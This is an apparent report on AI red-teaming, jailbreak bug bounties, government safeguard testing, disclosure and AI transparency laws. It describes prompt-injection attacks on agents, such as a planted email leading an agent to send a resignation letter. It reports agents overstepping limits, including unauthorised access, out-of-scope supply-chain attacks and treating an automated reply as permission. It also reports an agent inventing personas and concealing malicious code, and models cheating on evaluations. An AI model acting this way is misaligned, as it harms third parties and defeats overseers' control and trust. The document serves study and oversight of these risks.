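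Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on successful attacks. On a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. A developer that stopped there would have had good news to publish. Instead, the team let the automated attackers adapt to the new model, with these results for attempts to steal a passport number:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
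|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but an attacker would use whichever method works best, and for the calendar that method still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, so the protection only partly carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

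Shi and colleagues say that without the adapted attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. They are right, although the 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable. The 18% covers a large set of old attacks on five other tools, while the 94.6% is for the single best attack in one scenario.

When the team added a second defence, a warning telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, the 94.6% fell to 6.2%. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example when it books a flight. The team suspects that the warning works better in its simple tests, where the attacker needs only one wrong action, than it would against a longer attack.

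### OpenAI's trained attackers

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it had trained a model to attack the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks. The attacker could try an idea in a simulator, see the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revise the attack before its final attempt. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

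OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. But it published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

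OpenAI's next account, *GPT‑Red*, published on 15 July 2026, contains more numbers. It describes an attacker, also called GPT-Red, that the company trained at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test against GPT-5.1, an older model, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say in its post how many attempts each side had, and a difference in attempts could explain part of the gap. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

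OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, after which Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks (those that arrive in the chat itself). This is a large improvement, but Sol had trained against the same attacker that tested it. GPT-Red can adjust an attack as it goes, but OpenAI doesn't report training GPT-Red further against the finished Sol, which would be a much harder test.

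The rate for indirect attacks, which matter more for an agent that reads web pages, is also much higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI added Sol's average indirect rate to its system card. It was 3.77%, about 75 times the direct rate. The two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

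OpenAI published the GPT-Red results two days after agents in one of its own tests, some of them running on Sol, lost their access to Hugging Face. No outsider had planted instructions for those agents. GPT-Red's published tests measure whether an outsider can hijack a model, so a model can do very well on them and still break the rules to finish its own task. Choosing the threat, the first step of the loop, therefore limits what the later steps can find.

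### Paying outsiders to break the safeguards

OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red. Bug bounties let a company draw on many people's ideas without hiring them. The best-documented example is Anthropic's test of its classifiers, the filters around Claude.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited independent red-teamers to attack a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about dangerous science. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

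The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. Anthropic improved it and tested the new version with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

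In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite its filters. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four participants or teams got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

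Two conditions made this easier than a real attack. A program graded each answer immediately, while a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness they found. But real attackers have more than a week, and one who needs only a single dangerous answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

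Later rounds offered more money. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for breaking an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent programme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on biological threats, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. Participants get free access to a model with the same filters as Anthropic's latest product.

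OpenAI first ran separate bounty rounds for particular models. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the main reward.

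| Programme | Challenge | Entry | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | Ten questions | By invitation | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Open to the public | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, permanent programme | A set of biological questions | By application, with a nondisclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | By application | $25,000 |
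| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five biological questions | By application | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, permanent programme | A set biological challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | By application, with a nondisclosure agreement | $50,000 |

The rising rewards may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that the companies want more people to look. Results from OpenAI's earlier rounds would help readers decide, but in its July announcement OpenAI didn't report how many people took part or whether anyone won.

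Anthropic's confidentiality terms are strict. Participants in its permanent programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has repaired, or to describe the questions, the filters or the models they tested. Keeping the questions secret is sensible because they are about biological weapons, but the rule on repaired jailbreaks is more debatable.

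### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a red team makes *n* independent attempts and the safeguard holds every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, it holds on any one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

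After 1,000 attempts with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. It may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. If the rate were above 0.3%, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A rate of 0.3% can still mean many failures on a busy service. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 is an attack like those in the test, up to 30 of those 10,000 attacks could succeed every day. The red team would need 30,000 clean attempts to lower this ceiling to one a day. If ordinary conversations could trigger the same failure, 1,000 clean attempts would be consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day.

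Even these ceilings are too optimistic for deliberate attacks, because the calculation treats attempts as independent, and 1,000 rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants averaged about 900 exchanges each with the model, many of which were presumably variations on the same approach.

It makes more sense to count people. None of the 183 participants in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak, so up to 3/183, or about 1.6%, of similar people might be able to find one. That would be up to five or six of the 339 people in the public challenge. One participant or team succeeded, or two counting the borderline case, which is well within what the first bounty's result allowed. The comparison is rough because the filters and the questions had changed.

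The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers look for methods the test missed. Once someone finds a method that works, they can reuse it and tell others, so the share of attacks that succeed can rise very quickly. Because this can start with a single discovery, the existence of a universal jailbreak matters much more than how rarely people find one.

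Finally, attackers can try more than once. If each indirect attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets are harder than others, but a low average success rate is little protection against a persistent attacker, which is a good reason to monitor live use for repeated failures. Government teams that test safeguards before and after release also tend to find a way through. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

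### When to make a flaw public

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually wait for a repair before they publish, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned that an AI developer may have no quick repair to offer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, so publishing it can do harm even after the repair.

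The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute discussed bug bounties in a joint post in September 2025, titled *From bugs to bypasses* on the institute's site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies think bounties could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage people to report flaws responsibly. They want each programme to define success clearly and make reports easy to track and reproduce, and they want developers to address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders.

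They also warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company without mature security and disclosure processes might mishandle the reports it receives.

The magazine's headline overstates the two bodies' position. They support programmes that invite reports from outsiders, but they left open how public the programmes should be. They also asked how to judge the severity of a flaw when nobody knows where people will use the model. The same jailbreak could be harmless in a homework helper but serious in an agent with access to a bank account.

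Anthropic has different disclosure rules for ordinary security flaws and jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's general disclosure policy, in which the company supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. A bounty participant who finds a jailbreak may have to keep it secret indefinitely. The risk that others will copy a published jailbreak justifies some of this difference, but a company could still publish useful facts without describing the method, such as how many people took part, how many universal jailbreaks they found, and how long each repair took. Anthropic published most of this information after its public challenge, along with the general kinds of method that had worked.

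### Shared reporting and legal protection

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at an October 2024 workshop, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. He said that conventional security testing has rules about whom to inform and when, but that he had no such procedure for AI flaws. For example, if other companies have built the flawed model into their products, it isn't clear whether the researcher should tell only the developer or those companies too.

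At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for "coordinated flaw disclosure" that would adapt the existing reporting system for software. It includes automated checks of reports and a process for settling disputes. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, is more pessimistic about adapting existing processes, arguing that problems such as who owns a vulnerability and how to treat intellectual property remain unresolved.

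AI companies also differ considerably in whether and how they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). If a company's policy covers only its website and servers, a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. A shared reporting system would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since one report could warn all of those companies.

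Researchers also worry about being punished for testing AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a promise that a company won't punish people who test its systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined the policies of seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

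In January 2026, HackerOne, the company that runs Anthropic's bounty, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if a third party does. HackerOne has a financial interest in more companies running bounty programmes, but the promise is still useful.

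Adopting a safe harbour is voluntary, and according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, each company still decides which of its systems a programme covers. A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be doing "security" research.

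A company that runs a bug bounty can choose whom to admit and what they may test. A researcher who wants to study something else, or to publish the result, still needs legal protection outside the programme.

### Whether red-teaming is for show

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her complaint was about evaluation in general, but it also applies to red-teaming, where a developer can choose a threat it handles well, limit the attackers' time, define success narrowly and publish only the good results.

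The programmes described here are better than that, though not equally good. Google published a 94.6% attack success rate against its own newly trained model, and Anthropic reported that a member of the public or a team had beaten its filters within a week. A company that only wanted publicity would probably have left these results out. OpenAI's account of Atlas describes a real repair but gives readers no way to judge it. OpenAI also trained Sol against GPT-Red, so Sol's low failure rate against GPT-Red is less convincing than a low rate against an unfamiliar attacker would be.

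A developer with a serious programme should report failures as well as successes, say what it repaired, and retest the repair with attackers who have had time to adapt. It should also say how much effort the attackers put in, because finding no jailbreaks in 3,000 hours is much stronger evidence than finding none in an afternoon.

Even a serious bug bounty programme can miss a simple problem. In March 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for a way past its biological-weapons filters while those filters were still off on its human feedback platforms. Bounty participants could not have discovered that gap, because they attack a version with the filters on.

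## Government teams that test safeguards before and after release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models and safeguards under voluntary agreements with developers. They see much more than bounty participants, who usually attack a finished product without knowing how its safeguards work. Both government bodies began in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes and took these names in 2025. The American body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), it gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

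Both bodies can tell a developer about a flaw, but neither is a regulator, so they can't order a repair or stop a release. Their main advantage over private testers is what governments know about weapons, spies and criminals. CAISI said in May 2026 that its agreements allow tests in classified settings and that specialists from across government can take part. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements.

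### Months of attack and repair at OpenAI

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July, and of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, even a harmful one
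- the company's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

OpenAI also turned off some protections so that AISI could attack one part of the system at a time, and it disabled the account bans that would have locked the testers out. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why it missed something, which would otherwise take a lot of guesswork.

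AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI found more than a dozen flaws that the two teams documented in detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its filters. Several flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the whole product, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

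AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the tests, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings along the way. OpenAI infers that the company would probably notice and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is plausible, but OpenAI is predicting it from the number of warnings, because the bans were off during the tests.

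CAISI instead tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. Early access helped it learn how the product was built, and it attacked the product after release. It found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but when the team combined them with an attack on the AI agent, they worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

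That speed is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how fast a company can repair a jailbreak. CAISI's attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly. The biological safeguards took months of repeated work, and OpenAI gives no repair times for the dozen or more flaws that AISI found.

Most of the public record of this work comes from the companies that the governments tested. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for the American testing. OpenAI published some unflattering facts, but it chose which flaws to describe.

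### The parallel work at Anthropic

Before and after release, both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that its bounty participants attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similarly deep access. The testers had models with protection ranging from none to full, documents about known weaknesses, and the filters' scores during testing. They were in touch with Anthropic daily at critical times.

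The government teams found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic decided that blocking one of these would leave related attacks open, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class. A company that only counted closed reports might have chosen the quicker repair. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flaws or the time each repair took, so readers can't compare its record with OpenAI's.

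Anthropic sees government testing and bounties as complementary. Bounties bring in many different reports from a large group of people, while a specialist team that has studied the system for months can find subtler problems. The specialists also have information that real attackers lack, so some of the failures they find would be very hard for anyone else to discover, and their success rate probably overstates the danger to the public. A developer trying to repair its safeguards can reasonably accept that overstatement because the testing finds more flaws.

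### When the UK institute tests again

In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute proposed testing whenever the risk might have risen in a meaningful way. It gave three such occasions:

- **A more capable model.** A model beats the previous best on general tests, either during training or after release.
- **A significant change to a released system.** The developer connects the model to new tools, trains it further for a particular field, or lets it handle much longer inputs.
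- **An outside advance.** Somebody finds a new way around safeguards, or publishes software that gets more out of existing models.

AISI presented this as a more sophisticated approach than its practice at the time, so it shouldn't be read as a fixed schedule. The need to retest is easiest to miss after an outside advance, because the developer hasn't changed anything. AISI has produced such advances itself, including an automated technique, introduced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That gave developers good reason to retest even safeguards that had passed every test in January.

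To save time, AISI planned to start with cheap tests and continue only if they showed something worrying:

| Tier | Method | Time | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | To find possible concerns quickly |
| 2: standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in a worrying ability |
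| 3: elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift trials | Up to several weeks | After a large jump in ability or a worrying result in tier 2 |

Under this plan, a falsely reassuring result in tier 1 could lead testers to skip the better tests, a problem AISI listed as an open question. Tier 3 can also take longer than the 10 to 14 days' notice that outside testers often get before a release. AISI added that the science was too young for its results to certify a system as safe.

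### From minutes to hours

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. But the quality of safeguards varied widely between systems, and AISI still found a way past all of them.

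In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This result covers one model and one kind of misuse, so it can't show a trend, but it is consistent with the earlier figure of "several hours" and gives no sign that safeguards had become much harder to break since December.

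Several hours is a real obstacle for a curious amateur but a small one for an organised group. The time also depends heavily on the attacker. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, though they faced different filters and a different task. One expert team's time is most useful for comparing systems that team attacked under the same conditions.

### What governments publish

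AISI publishes many of its tests of what models can do. On 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported how an earlier version had behaved in simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. AISI switched off the filters meant to block cyber attacks, gave the model a security task, and counted how often it completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people use) against targets outside the task.

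| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The vague reply may therefore account for some of the 29.2%. Repeating the test with a clear "no" as the reply would show whether asking for permission makes the model any safer.

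AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. AISI still thought the model could possibly attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. The percentages measure the model's behaviour without OpenAI's normal safeguards, which are meant to block such attacks, so they don't measure the risk from the public product.

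AISI's next major cyber result, on 1 December, came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, but a model with a true rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

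Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits the institute acknowledged in this test, including disabled safeguards, a small and unusual network, and no human defenders or AI system responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, which AISI hadn't intended. The result shows a large improvement over Sol under the same conditions, but a company with a good security team can't use it to estimate how likely a break-in is.

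TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the results of AISI's cyber test came out. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI could therefore use the findings before release, but organisations that might have to defend themselves against the model had to wait until they were published.

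The American government has been less open about its testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not include the results. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measures testers would use. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Testers have good reasons to keep their questions secret, but outsiders need to know at least the general method to judge whether a test was serious.

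### Access that a company can refuse

The April 2026 test of GPT-5.5 shows how a voluntary arrangement can fail at the last step. After AISI found a jailbreak, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test whether that version worked. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

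Hashim accepted that the repair might be good and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans gave further protection, but he objected that no developer should make this decision alone. The public has an independent account of the flaw in GPT-5.5 but not of the repair. The 2025 work on biological safeguards was more convincing because AISI also attacked the repaired versions.

In November 2026, a House of Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee noted that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, and it wants a separate regulator that could require companies to get independent checks. The government currently has to rely on requests, as in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a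 line in the sand*, where the prime minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation.

The institutes don't need permission to test models that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the testers get no private information about how their developers built these models.

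A government evaluator also has to be independent of its own government. Tom's Hardware reported in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. It had also lost a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. There may be an ordinary administrative reason for this, but the administration also wants American companies to win a race with China, and an evaluator close to the White House might find it harder to publish bad news about one of those companies.

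### Harm caused by the tests themselves

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers often remove its protections and give it realistic tools. By the end of July 2026, this had led to real attacks in three sets of tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber tests, after a mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations.

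AISI was comparing two simulated networks. In AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute explains that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It ran seven models 122 times in total and later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
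| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but for Mythos 5 the share was about 21%. Even the 21% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left.

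In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

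The institute gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and lack of cyber filters.

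AISI also had some warning before the behaviour began on 25 July. On 21 July, OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack, and AISI itself had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The methods included attacking the test's infrastructure and searching for answers online. AISI concedes that it didn't reconsider the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

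A general security alert on 28 July revealed the problem. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. None of the agents had broken out of the institute's test environment, since they already had permission to use the internet.

AISI reported the incident to GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also published its findings with a technical report, which the legal news service Out-Law says is 35 pages long. It planned an independent review by METR but had not yet settled the scope. Outside review matters as much here as it did at OpenAI, because AISI had investigated its own mistake.

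The institute announced these changes to its testing:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and finer controls will limit what an agent can reach.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will check that it can solve the task in the intended way.
- AISI will search its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

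On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and remaining work. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The September simulations of GPT-6 Astra followed from the same problem and let AISI look for supply-chain attacks without exposing any real project. AISI also ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so its mistake with the router gave the models access only to an imaginary company.

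## Laws and accords that require publication or audits

Most outside checks on AI companies, including AISI's tests of unreleased models, need the company's consent. Three American states and the European Union now make some of this work compulsory, mostly by requiring developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly audit starting in 2028.

### Four sets of rules

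California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from it. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must still comply with the Act.

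| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California | Large developers | Developers of models that could pose systemic risk, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
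| What goes only to the regulator | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports, among other filings | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
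| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside tests of the model under the code, with exceptions |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

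A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of its staff using a model. The company must then follow the framework, so a previously voluntary policy becomes enforceable. But the company still writes the policy, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A vague framework is hard to violate, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

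With each new model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how involved outside evaluators were, which it can do in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will report on incidents once a year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Illinois has a similar private reporting requirement. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers there will send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency.

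European regulators should see more than California's, because under the code the Commission's AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, including the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see less than in California, since a company can skip the published summary if it isn't needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Redactions and silent omissions

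In California, a developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. New York's amended act takes a similar approach.

California's rule on redactions is stricter than some of the voluntary arrangements. In its four-company assessment, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, whereas a reader of a Californian framework should be able to tell when anything has been redacted. But nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions. The law also doesn't weigh trade secrets against the public's interest in the information, whereas the Seoul commitments were at least an attempt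 to do so.

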